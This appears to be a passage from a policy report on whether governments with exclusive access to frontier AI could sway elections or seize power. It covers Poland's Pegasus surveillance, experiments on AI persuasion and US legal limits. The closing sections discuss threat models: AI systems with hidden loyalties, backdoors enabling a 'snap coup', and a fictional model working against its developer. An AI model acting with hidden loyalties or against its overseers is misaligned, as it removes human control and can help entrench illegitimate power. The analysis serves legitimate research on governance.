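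The record after 2001 mostly shows overreach in surveillance whose declared target was terrorism. The government collected far more than the law allowed or relied on legal interpretations that it kept secret. The oversight board found no sign that officials had used the telephone records for political purposes. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Congress about 12 cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused its surveillance systems, several of them to spy on lovers or spouses. A 2014 disclosure is harder to classify. The Intercept, a news website, published documents listing the email accounts of five prominent American Muslims among those the government had monitored, including that of Faisal Gill, a Republican lawyer who had run for the Virginia legislature. Officials said that they did not target anyone for political views, but the documents did not include a reason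 for monitoring him.

The lack of evidence of electoral spying after 2001 is reassuring, because Snowden took a huge number of documents and reporters looked hard for such cases. But it doesn't prove that no such spying happened, since the NSA's files on senators stayed secret for decades and a small operation on a president's orders might leave few records.

Secret overreach can also affect elections without spying on candidates. The New York Times had drafted its story on warrantless surveillance before the November 2004 election but held it after the White House argued that publication would harm national security. It published the story in December 2005, after Bush had won a second term. Voters had chosen a president without knowing about a programme that his own Justice Department had thought partly illegal. Leaders of the opposing party knew about the programme but could not tell them.

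## Pegasus spyware and Poland's 2019 election

Poland is a much clearer case of spying on an electoral rival than the NSA's watch lists. In 2019 a state agency repeatedly broke into the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's campaign for parliament, and state television broadcast altered versions of his messages. The governing party, the national-conservative Law and Justice (PiS), won that election and lost power in 2023.

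### The software and the agency that bought it

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Operators can install it remotely without the phone's owner noticing, then read messages and files, track the phone's location, listen to calls, and turn on the microphone and camera. Senat RP's *Raport końcowy z prac Komisji Nadzwyczajnej do spraw wyjaśnienia przypadków nielegalnej inwigilacji* (2023), the final report of a special committee of the Polish Senate, says that operators can also add and change files on the phone. The committee argued that no Polish surveillance law could cover Pegasus, because those laws let agents collect information but not create or alter it.

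The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA) bought Pegasus in September 2017 through a company called Matic. The Justice Ministry paid 25 million zlotys from its Justice Fund, which exists to help victims of crime and former prisoners. The full system cost 33.4 million zlotys, according to UA.News' *Sejm commission finds Pegasus use illegal*.

By law, only the state budget may finance the CBA. Poland's audit office found the transfer during a routine check of the 2017 accounts. The paperwork mentioned only special equipment for detecting and preventing crime, not Pegasus. The auditors reported the breach in July 2018. Two years later the official in charge of discipline in public finances refused to open a case, calling the spending effective and the breach negligible.

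### Thirty-three break-ins

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that examines phones for spyware, identified the Polish victims in December 2021. It found that Pegasus had probably broken into Brejza's phone 33 times between April 26 and October 23, 2019, from the European Parliament campaign to ten days after the national election. The Senate report gives October 25 as the end date in one place, but the difference doesn't affect the case. Amnesty International's own laboratory confirmed the hacking in January 2022, according to its *Use of Pegasus spyware to hack politicians highlights threat to civil society* (2022). *Amnesty International verifies Polish senator was hacked with Pegasus spyware* (2022), an Associated Press report published by PBS, said the phone was hacked "multiple times".

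Citizen Lab also found at least 18 break-ins to the phone of Roman Giertych, a lawyer for the opposition leader Donald Tusk. A third victim was Ewa Wrzosek, a prosecutor who opposed the government's changes to the judiciary. Apple had warned her about the attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Poland denies using NSO's Pegasus spyware for political ends*.

The Senate committee matched the break-ins to the political calendar. One fell on the day the opposition presented its candidates, another on the day Brejza registered as a Senate candidate, and another in the last week of the campaign. These matches are weaker evidence than they look, because a campaign manager has something important to do almost every day, and 33 break-ins in six months would coincide with several such events by chance. It matters more that the agency could read Brejza's phone through most of two campaigns.

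A forensic examination can show when Pegasus was on a phone, but it does not by itself identify the customer. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab told the senators that an operator he called "White Eagle" had been active in Poland since November 2017, about six weeks after the CBA bought the spyware. PiS politicians now defend the surveillance as lawful, which leaves little doubt that Polish agencies carried it out.

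### The altered messages

On August 25, 2019, seven weeks before the vote, the state broadcaster TVP began showing material from Brejza's phone. Its main evening news repeatedly presented what it said was one of his emails. According to the Senate committee, the "email" combined 19 old text messages he had sent to different people at different times. Other broadcasts swapped senders and recipients. The committee said the original texts contained nothing damaging.

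The stated reason for watching Brejza was a fraud in Inowrocław, where his father, Ryszard, was mayor. People had collected money on false invoices for promotional goods. Ryszard had reported the fraud to prosecutors himself in 2017. A year later the main suspect, a former PiS activist, accused both Brejzas, and the CBA opened an operation in which it code-named the son "Rattlesnake". The committee concluded that the accusation was a pretext. When it reported, the son had not become a defendant in any of the criminal cases.

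In December 2023 a court in Bydgoszcz ordered TVP to apologise and pay Brejza 200,000 zlotys. The judgment also confirmed that Pegasus was used on his phone, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish state TV ordered to apologise over publishing messages of politician hacked* (2023). This is the firmest legal finding about the campaign, because it links the spyware to the broadcasts. It does not establish who gave the messages to TVP, and none of the criminal charges reported by early December 2026 appears to concern whoever did.

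### The defence: courts approved it

The PiS government said in 2021 that suggestions of political surveillance were unjustified. Radio Lublin's *Mariusz Kamiński o użyciu Pegasusa* (2024) reported a fuller defence from Mariusz Kamiński, who had supervised the secret services as a minister. He said that courts had approved every request, that experienced judges had been free to check and refuse them, and that critics should not treat those judges as fools. He also said the cases involved espionage, terrorism, murder, organised crime, corruption and tax fraud.

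Part of this defence is true. The justice ministry of the government that replaced PiS told a member of parliament that, according to prosecutors' findings up to that point, courts had approved every Pegasus operation in advance. Most of the surveillance also appears to have been unrelated to politics. Agencies used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022, according to TVN24's *Prosecutor General*, and its use peaked in 2021, when Poland had no national election. Prosecutors have so far recognised 44 people as victims, some of whom were not direct targets. The Senate report also cites press accounts that two people linked to PiS were under surveillance.

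But judges may not have understood what they were approving. A later inquiry by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, found that the agencies had not told the courts everything that Pegasus could do. A judge who thought he was authorising a wiretap might have been approving control of the whole phone. TASR's *Komisia pre kauzu Pegasus podala 11 trestných oznámení* reports that the police warned as early as 2017 that using the software would break Polish law. TVP Info's *Bodnar o Pegasusie* reports that in 2024 Adam Bodnar, then prosecutor general, cited the audit office in arguing that courts should receive all the available material and be able to consult an independent body. In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in a case brought by a lawyer and several activists, that Polish law on secret surveillance lacked adequate safeguards.

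Brejza and others have taken their own complaints to the same court. In *Poland* (2025), a submission in those cases, Amnesty International asked for a ban on highly invasive spyware, arguing that the technology itself is incompatible with human rights law. If so, approval by a properly informed judge would not make its use lawful.

The handling of Giertych's data is harder to defend as crime-fighting. In 2020 Bogdan Święczkowski, then national prosecutor, obtained 15 disks of material from the lawyer's phone. The CBA's deputy head warned him that they held legally privileged communications and no evidence that could justify a criminal case. Święczkowski had them all copied before returning them, and his office did not tell the CBA about the copies. This account comes from Polish press reports relayed by Haberler's *Polonya'da Pegasus soruşturmasında Ziobro ve Swieczkowski'ye suçlama bekleniyor*,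 and no court has tested it. If it is accurate, a court's consent to the original surveillance would not explain why a senior prosecutor kept copies of an opposition lawyer's files.

### Two inquiries and a criminal investigation

The opposition lost the 2019 Sejm election but won control of the Senate, which voted 52 to 45 in January 2022 to set up its inquiry. PiS refused to nominate members. The committee could not compel anyone to testify, and every serving or former official it invited from the government's side stayed away. An academic expert also withdrew just before his hearing, saying his superiors had firmly advised him not to attend.

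After Tusk became prime minister in December 2023, the Sejm set up an inquiry with the power to summon witnesses. The Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges PiS majorities had chosen, ruled in September 2024 that the Sejm had created the inquiry unlawfully. Tusk's side did not recognise the tribunal's rulings, and the inquiry carried on. In October 2026 the six members present at its last meeting unanimously adopted a report concluding that the purchase of Pegasus, its transfer to the agencies and its use against the government's opponents had all been illegal.

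The inquiry held Kamiński, his deputy Maciej Wąsik, Święczkowski and the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro politically responsible, and sent prosecutors 11 notifications of possible crimes, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa* (2026). PiS boycotted the closed session on the report, held on December 1. Its spokesman wanted the transcript declassified so that Poles could see how little the inquiry had found for the 6 million zlotys it cost, according to Infokava's *Tusk says Poland's previous government wiretapped him with Pegasus*.

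Prosecutors had questioned 236 witnesses and named nine suspects by then. The main steps they have announced, or that the press has reported, are these:

| Date | Who | Accusation or decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Michał Woś, former deputy justice minister | Indictment over the 25 million zlotys from the Justice Fund |
| February 2026 | Former heads of the Internal Security Agency and Military Counterintelligence | Allowing the use of a system without security accreditation |
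| June 2026 | One serving and two former CBA officers | Exceeding their powers and falsifying official statements |
| November 2026 | Święczkowski | The Constitutional Tribunal's judges agreed to his prosecution |
| November 2026 | A former national police chief | Allowing the police to use the unaccredited system |

No criminal court appears to have convicted anyone by early December 2026. Most of the charges concern money and missing paperwork, which prosecutors can prove from documents. Rzeczpospolita's *Zarzuty dla trzech osób z CBA ws. Pegasusa* (2026) links the June charges to the surveillance of a lawyer, so those charges bear more directly on the political question.

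The investigators have political interests too. Tusk's justice minister is also the prosecutor general, and Tusk's wife and daughter are among the recognised victims. The judge who passed on the tribunal's consent had taken over from Święczkowski only in October, after suspending him as the tribunal's president. Poland's president, a PiS ally, does not recognise her as a judge, according to The Insider's *Премьер Польши Туск заявил, что израильский разработчик шпионской программы Pegasus имел полный*. A conviction would therefore do little to persuade many PiS voters.

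Tusk has also gone further than his own experts by saying that NSO had "full access" to the data. Specialists at the Internal Security Agency found that the CBA lacked passwords for some administrator accounts and that NSO had "exclusive control" of the server that infected phones, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*. Intercepted data also travelled through servers abroad. But the experts did not establish whether NSO looked at any of it, according to Antena 3's *Scandalul Pegasus în Polonia* (2026). There is also no public evidence that anyone hacked Tusk's own phone, though the agencies heard him when he spoke to Giertych.

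The CBA could use Pegasus but had only partial custody of it, because NSO, the supplier, kept control of an essential part. That control did not protect Brejza. A supplier's ability to switch a tool off is a safeguard only if the supplier knows how the customer is using the tool and is willing to lose the sale.

### Did it help PiS stay in office?

PiS won about 44 percent of the vote in October 2019, against 27 percent for Brejza's coalition. The broadcasts would have had to move a very large number of voters to change which party came first. They could more easily have affected whether PiS won a majority, since it took 235 of the Sejm's 460 seats, only five more than half.

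The Senate told its committee to assess how the surveillance had affected the electoral process, and SecurityWeek reported that one aim was to determine whether the 2019 election had been fair. Brejza told the committee that PiS had used material obtained through Pegasus in the campaign. The evidence the committee presented on his case consists of the break-in dates, the broadcasts and his testimony. It supports a finding that the contest was unequal, but it can't be used to estimate how many votes the surveillance changed.

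No published study appears to have isolated that number, and it is hard to see how one could. Researchers would need to compare voters who saw the altered email with similar voters who did not, but TVP's regular viewers already leaned towards PiS, and the channel constantly attacked the opposition with material that had nothing to do with spyware. Any advantage from knowing a rival's plans in advance would not show up in opinion polls, and nobody has publicly shown that PiS's campaign staff received such information.

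PiS's defeat in 2023 doesn't settle the matter either. After four more years in office, the party again won the most votes but could not form a majority, so a government that had spied on its opponents could still lose power. But the recorded use of Pegasus ended in 2022, and by then the scandal was public. The election therefore doesn't show how PiS would have done if the spyware had still been in use and still secret.

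Voters in 2019 could not take the surveillance into account, because Citizen Lab did not expose it until more than two years later. Citizen Lab could detect it because Pegasus leaves traces on the victim's phone, which an outsider can examine without the government's permission. If an agency instead used a frontier model to search messages it already held, the search would leave no traces on the victim's phone. Even though the spying in Poland was exposed, the criminal charges came only after the government had changed, so those responsible would have had little to fear from prosecutors if the spying had kept PiS in power.

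## Whether exclusive use of frontier AI would help a government win elections

Nobody could measure how many votes the spying in Poland was worth, but researchers have measured some of what AI could do for a party in office. Exclusive access to a frontier model might help an incumbent in four ways:

- The model could talk voters round, one conversation at a time.
- It could help officials find out what their opponents are planning or hiding.
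- It could test messages and policies faster than a rival's staff can.
- Officials who alone know what the model can do could choose when the public finds out.

Of the ways AI could help a government win elections, researchers have run large experiments only on persuasion. Exclusive access would help with persuasion only if the best model changes people's opinions more than publicly available models do.

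### How far a conversation moves people

Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that Nature published alongside the study, reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. About a third of this effect remained a month later. The commentary puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

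The chatbots moved opponents further than supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris model for about six minutes. In similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. David Rand, a senior member of the team, said that about one participant in 10 in those two countries reported a change in voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Voters outside an experiment can also close the chat window.

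Effects on opinions about single policies are larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues paired almost 77,000 British adults with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Agreement rose by an average of 9.4 points more than in a control group. A month later, people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o still showed between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift. But a voter can change her mind about one policy and still vote for the same party, which may be why Lin's team found smaller effects on the choice of a president.

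Models were most persuasive in these experiments when researchers told them to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. This instruction beat a plain request to be persuasive by 2.3 points, but it also made the strongest models less accurate. With it, 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other prompts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. Britain's AI Security Institute supported the work. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points on the 0-to-100 scale. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.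 In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 payment to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage came mostly from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

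In September 2026 the researchers questioned many of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had disappeared, and neither the AI's nor the humans' effect on donations was still detectable. A party that used a chatbot in January would therefore gain little from it in a November election, though conversations in the last few weeks before the election could still help.

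### Whether the best model persuades best

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models of very different sizes write short political messages, then tested the messages on almost 26,000 people. The best models at the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic.

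Model size mattered slightly more in conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. The researchers found no reliable gain from size among commercial models, which companies train further in their own ways after the first stage. Grok-3, the largest model in the study, was trained with an estimated 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o, but it moved people by about 9 points, while a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by almost 12. That version also beat an older GPT-4o of the same size by 3.5 points, more than the researchers expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

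They also trained a separate system on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. An opposition party could do the same without an AI company's permission, because anyone can download the model.

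Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, think by contrast that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. In their August 2025 experiment, four chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college fees by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Earlier experiments with older models found no such difference. But general ability does not explain the ranking of the four chatbots well. Grok 4, which excelled on a hard test of expert knowledge, was the least persuasive on immigration, at 18.8 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive, at 22.4. All four were on sale to the public, so any party could have used the most persuasive one.

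None of these experiments included Mythos or another restricted model. A future model could be much more persuasive than the trend suggests, and these researchers could not have detected this. On present evidence, a government with exclusive use of a model would probably gain at most a few points per conversation about a policy over rivals with good public models.

A government might find it easier to keep data secret than a model, especially data on which conversations persuaded people. Britain's AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most of their transcripts, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models. But the reply-choosing system made commercial models that were already persuasive only about 0.6 points more so.

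Files on individual citizens may also help a government persuade voters less than people fear. Tailoring arguments to a person's stated views, age, party and similar facts added 0.43 points on average in the 2025 experiments. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. These studies tailored messages using ordinary survey answers, so the results may not apply to a government that has people's tax returns or private messages.

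### A worked example

If a government's chatbot talks to 10 percent of voters, moves each of them 3 points toward the government on a preference scale, and half of the effect lasts until election day, the government gains 0.10 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points of vote share. These inputs are illustrative, and counting a point on a preference scale as a point of vote share is only roughly right.

| Case | Voters reached | Effect in points | Share that lasts | Gain in vote share, in points |
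|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10% | 3 | 50% | 0.15 |
| Low | 1% | 2 | 14% | 0.003 |
| Middle | 10% | 2.5 | 33% | 0.08 |
| High | 20% | 10 | 42% | 0.84 |

The effects in the last three rows come from Lin's experiments, and the shares of those effects that last come from the follow-up surveys. The high case overstates the effect because it assumes that every voter responds like the most persuadable opposition supporters in Canada and Poland.

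Reach is the weakest input, and the 1 and 10 percent figures are guesses. The 20 percent is the share of American voters who planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, according to a survey by political consultants cited in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026). Asking a chatbot about a candidate is very different from arguing with a government's chatbot for ten minutes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that, including the cost of getting voters' attention, chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and ordinary campaigning $100, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

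The opposition can offset most of this gain by reaching another 10 percent of voters with a public model that moves them by 3 points. If the government's model has had ten times as much training compute, the 2025 results suggest that it would be about 17 percent more persuasive and move people by 3.5 points, which would reduce the government's net gain from 0.15 points to 0.025. If the government's advantage is as large as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, about 40 percent, its net gain is 0.06 points. If the opposition reaches twice as many voters as the government, the opposition has a net gain of about 0.125 points despite having the weaker model.

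Early access to a model helps a government win an election only if it covers the last weeks of the campaign. The public waited 12 days longer than OpenAI's partners for GPT-5.6, but that was in June and July, and nobody could have turned that head start into many votes in November.

A gain of 0.025 points could still decide a very close race. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million, and 0.025 points of that total is about 1,500 votes. But such margins are rare, and nobody knows in advance where they will occur. Trump won Wisconsin by about 0.9 points in 2024, and taking the full 0.15 points from him would not have changed the result.

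### The ordinary advantage of holding office

Holding office already brings much larger advantages. In 2008 the economist David Lee compared districts where a party had barely won a seat in the House of Representatives with districts where it had barely lost. Winning added about eight percentage points to the party's share of the vote at the next election, nearly ten times the high case in the table. The political scientist Gary Jacobson found in 2015 that House members' personal advantage had shrunk to levels last seen in the 1950s, as voters became more loyal to parties.

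Sitting presidents have an advantage too. In 2008 the political scientist David Mayhew counted past presidential elections and found that the party in the White House kept it about two-thirds of the time when its president ran again, but only half the time when it ran somebody new. Presidents who have already won once may simply be better candidates. But Douglas Kriner and Andrew Reeves found in 2012 that the president's party did better in counties where federal spending had risen, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from holding office.

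Both parties benefit from the incumbency advantage in Congress, since each has many sitting members. Exclusive use of a model by the executive branch would help only the president's party. That party usually needs help in midterm elections, because it has lost House seats in almost all of them since the Second World War.

### Knowledge of opponents

Campaigns already use AI to study each other. American Bridge 21st Century, a group close to the Democrats, used it to research 250 Republican candidates and politicians and to help with deeper investigations of 17 House members, according to a New York Times report relayed by Arab 48 in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل بقوة إلى الحملات الانتخابية الأميركية رغم المخاوف* (2026). The group's president said the software finds leads and researchers then check them. A government with a better model would probably do this a little faster, but its opponents' voting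 records and old speeches are public.

Exclusive access would help a government far more with stealing an opponent's private information than with persuading voters. A safeguards-off version of a model that is good at hacking could help an agency get into a campaign's email, and could read the stolen archive much faster than the analysts who worked through Minaret's intercepts. An opposition party can use its own chatbots to counter the government's, but it can't respond to a theft it doesn't know about. Its technicians are also less likely to find the security flaw before the agency does if only the agency has the model.

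No experiment measures how many votes stolen information can win. The best-known American case is from 2016, when Russian military intelligence stole and leaked emails from the Democratic National Committee and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. In her book *Cyberwar* (2018), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication, argued that Russian interference had probably helped Trump win, partly by changing what the press covered. She acknowledged that she couldn't prove it.

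### Testing messages and policies

A party can use AI to test arguments before voters hear them. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4, a publicly available model, predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions correlated strongly with the real results. Campaigns also use AI to learn what voters are saying. Volunteers for Swing Left, a progressive group, record voice memos about their doorstep conversations, and software analyses hundreds of them to help campaigns adjust their messages, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*.

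A government with far more computing power than its rivals could run more tests, but the benefit of extra tests would probably shrink quickly. A campaign needs only a few good messages, and the reply-choosing system added little to models that were already persuasive.

Policy testing may be more valuable, because only the government can act on the results. Officials could use a strong model to find out which families would lose from a tax change and revise the plan before the opposition noticed. That would be better government, and voters might reasonably reward it. It would be unfair for officials to use public staff and data to work out where a spending programme would win the most votes, though governments could do this long before AI.

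### Choosing when to disclose

An administration that alone knew what a model could do might announce a defensive success just before an election, or conceal a dangerous flaw until after the vote. The law sets no deadline for officials to tell the public what a model can do. Voters in 2004 did not know about Bush's warrantless surveillance because the press held back the story, and a classified test result would be easier to keep secret than a programme with hundreds of participants.

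The 2016 election offers some evidence on how much timing matters. On October 28, eleven days before the vote, FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that agents had found more emails that might be relevant to their investigation of Hillary Clinton. Many of her supporters think this cost her the presidency. A 2017 review of the polls by the American Association for Public Opinion Research found mixed evidence at best that the letter had a meaningful effect. Comey was also serving under a Democratic president when he sent this unfavorable news about the Democratic candidate, so an agency's control over timing does not always help the party in power.

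Officials alone don't control when the public learns what a model can do, because the developer knows too. Anthropic itself announced Mythos's abilities in April 2026. To delay such an announcement, an administration would need the company's cooperation or a way to compel it.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI heavily in 2026, and most of the tools they used were commercially available. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted at least 220 campaign ads with AI-generated content. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $137 million airing them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to The Standard. Thirty-nine congressional candidates reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, according to Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ seçim kampanyalarının içinde*. The largest payment by any party or political committee was about $9,700, from the Republican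 National Committee.

Republicans and Democrats differed in their use of AI because of attitudes and money. Republicans took up the tools faster and bought them from well-funded private companies. Democratic consultants met objections from volunteers and unionised staff, and relied more on non-profit organisations, according to Arab 48.

Trump and the White House often shared plainly AI-generated videos during the election year, Ekonomim reports, and The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) had already described the official White House account on X posting AI-made memes of the president. Anyone could buy software that makes such videos, so this political use of AI is not evidence of exclusive access. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress to the Democrats, but one election in which many other things were happening can't show whether AI helped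 the Republicans.

An administration might gain more by influencing the chatbots that voters already use than by building its own. In the consultants' survey, at least 38 percent of voters had received election information from an AI search summary, far more than any government chatbot is likely to reach. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. Developers already make such choices. OpenAI, for example, bans the use of its products to make political advertisements, although two candidates reported using them to do so.

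A government that can delay a company's release has some leverage over these choices. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August asked whether officials had pressed companies to modify their models, and no answer appears to be public. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) notes that the companies were also under pressure from the right, which accused them of building models biased against conservatives. Journalists and researchers could detect a crude change by asking a chatbot the same questions every week, but a slight change in tone would be much harder to prove.

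### The legal limits

The Hatch Act of 1939 forbids civilian employees of the executive branch to use their official authority to affect an election. It also forbids most of them to do political work on duty or with government equipment. NSA employees face stricter rules and may not take an active part in a party's campaign even in their own time. An analyst who ran a restricted model for the president's campaign would therefore break the law, no matter who ordered it. The act does not cover the president, the vice president or members of the armed forces. The NSA's director has traditionally been a serving military officer, so Defense Department rules on political activity apply to the director instead.

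Enforcement of the Hatch Act is weakest against senior White House aides. When the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates violations, finds that one of them has broken the law, it can only report this to the president. In 2019 it recommended that Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, but he kept her. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the office.

The ban on covert action meant to influence American politics would cover an intelligence agency's secret campaign of fake voters, but not a post on an official account or a party's purchase of a chatbot.

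Spending laws also limit what a government can do. Since 1951 Congress has regularly barred agencies from using appropriated money for publicity or propaganda that it has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office interprets this as a ban on self-promotion, purely partisan material and material that hides the government's authorship. In 2004 it found that the health department had broken the rule by producing television reports on a new Medicare law without telling viewers who had made them. The Justice Department disagreed the next year, telling agencies that such reports were lawful if they only gave information. The Government Accountability Office can publish its findings but can't punish anyone.

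Courts can also act, but usually after the harm has occurred. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the Education Department changed its employees' automatic email replies to blame Democratic senators for it. A federal judge ruled in November that this violated the employees' right to free speech.

A chatbot that openly belonged to the government and explained the president's tax law would probably be legal under all these rules. Agencies may explain and defend their policies, and the experiments found that arguments dense with facts persuade best. The government would also reach people more easily than a campaign could, because they visit its websites to renew a passport or check a pension. Some would discount what they read. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions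 about economics when people thought it was politically biased. But the official chatbot would not need a secret or exclusive model, and the opposition has no government websites on which to answer it.

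## The argument that exclusive access could let leaders seize power

A small advantage with voters matters only to leaders who still have to win elections. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Forethought researchers Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), is about whether advanced AI could let leaders hold power without winning them. It covers both sudden coups and the slower process in which a government weakens courts, elections and other limits on its power until nobody can remove it.

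### Why leaders have needed other people

The argument holds that anyone trying to take or keep power illegally has always needed soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and enough of the public to go along, and that any of these people could refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament, but special forces officers refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

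American officials have refused too. After the 2020 election, Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse the result there, and pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes in Congress. Both men refused, though they were Republicans. When Trump considered putting an ally in charge of the Justice Department, its senior officials told him they would resign, and he dropped the plan.

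Davidson and his co-authors argue that leaders would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials if AI did their work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the idea to dictators, who need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. If AI could do that work on the dictator's orders, those supporters could no longer threaten to abandon him.

The Forethought researchers think three conditions would make a seizure of power more likely. Leaders could get AI systems that obey them personally, even when their orders are illegal. Someone at an AI developer could give systems hidden loyalties, so that they appear to serve the public but actually serve that person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to some AI capabilities.

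Security-agency custody bears most directly on exclusive access, because an agency could hold a model that nobody else can use. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes researchers who write that one person might, in the extreme, have millions of superintelligent systems, meaning AI far smarter than any human, helping to seize power. The researchers also expect exclusive access to help with political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

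These claims need different evidence. A president needs only a good adviser to search the law for loopholes, and officials must still act on the advice. Millions of AI systems that act in place of officials would be a much bigger change, and nobody has built them.

### Aschenbrenner's state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the government is the safer place for such power. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected companies to more or less "voluntarily" merge their efforts and work with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than the military employing the researchers directly.

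His main reason is security. He thinks a private company probably can't stop China from stealing its models, and that the researchers would have to work in a secure facility under constant monitoring. He also doubts that competing companies would slow down to fix safety problems.

Aschenbrenner considers private development itself a coup risk. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the help of employees, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The government has laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders. He points out that the American military could already seize power, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

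But if automation lets a chief executive act without the company's employees, it could also let a president act without the generals. The institutions that Aschenbrenner trusts have lasted partly because they needed people to staff them. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the project's checks and balances would operate. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the wartime atomic bomb project, and suggests Senate confirmation for the new project's key officials. Senators could then reject a bad candidate, but confirmation wouldn't let them see what an official later did with the model.

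*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also warns that a state could win the AI race and then lose control of its own government. An engineer or a foreign hacker could insert a backdoor, a hidden way to take command of the AI system, and use it for a "snap coup", even if the rules on paper were sound.

Some critics doubt that the government would need to take over the industry. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that Aschenbrenner imagines AI as a single powerful oracle and army. If AI is instead an ingredient in thousands of products, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling everyone who makes the ingredient. The American arrangements of 2026 look more like this, since the administration tested, restricted and bought models from several companies without merging the companies.

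### The committee in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a government takeover of the AI industry in detail in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast about an invented American company called OpenBrain. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone. In the other, people keep control of AI through a body called the Oversight Committee.

The committee begins in October 2027, after an insider leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's best model may be working against the company. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain so that officials and executives manage the project together. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but back off when employees protest. The committee then votes 6 to 4 to slow down.

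A month later the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the leading rival projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All members must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. They can also read the logs of one another's AI use, so no member can secretly ask the AI for help against the others.

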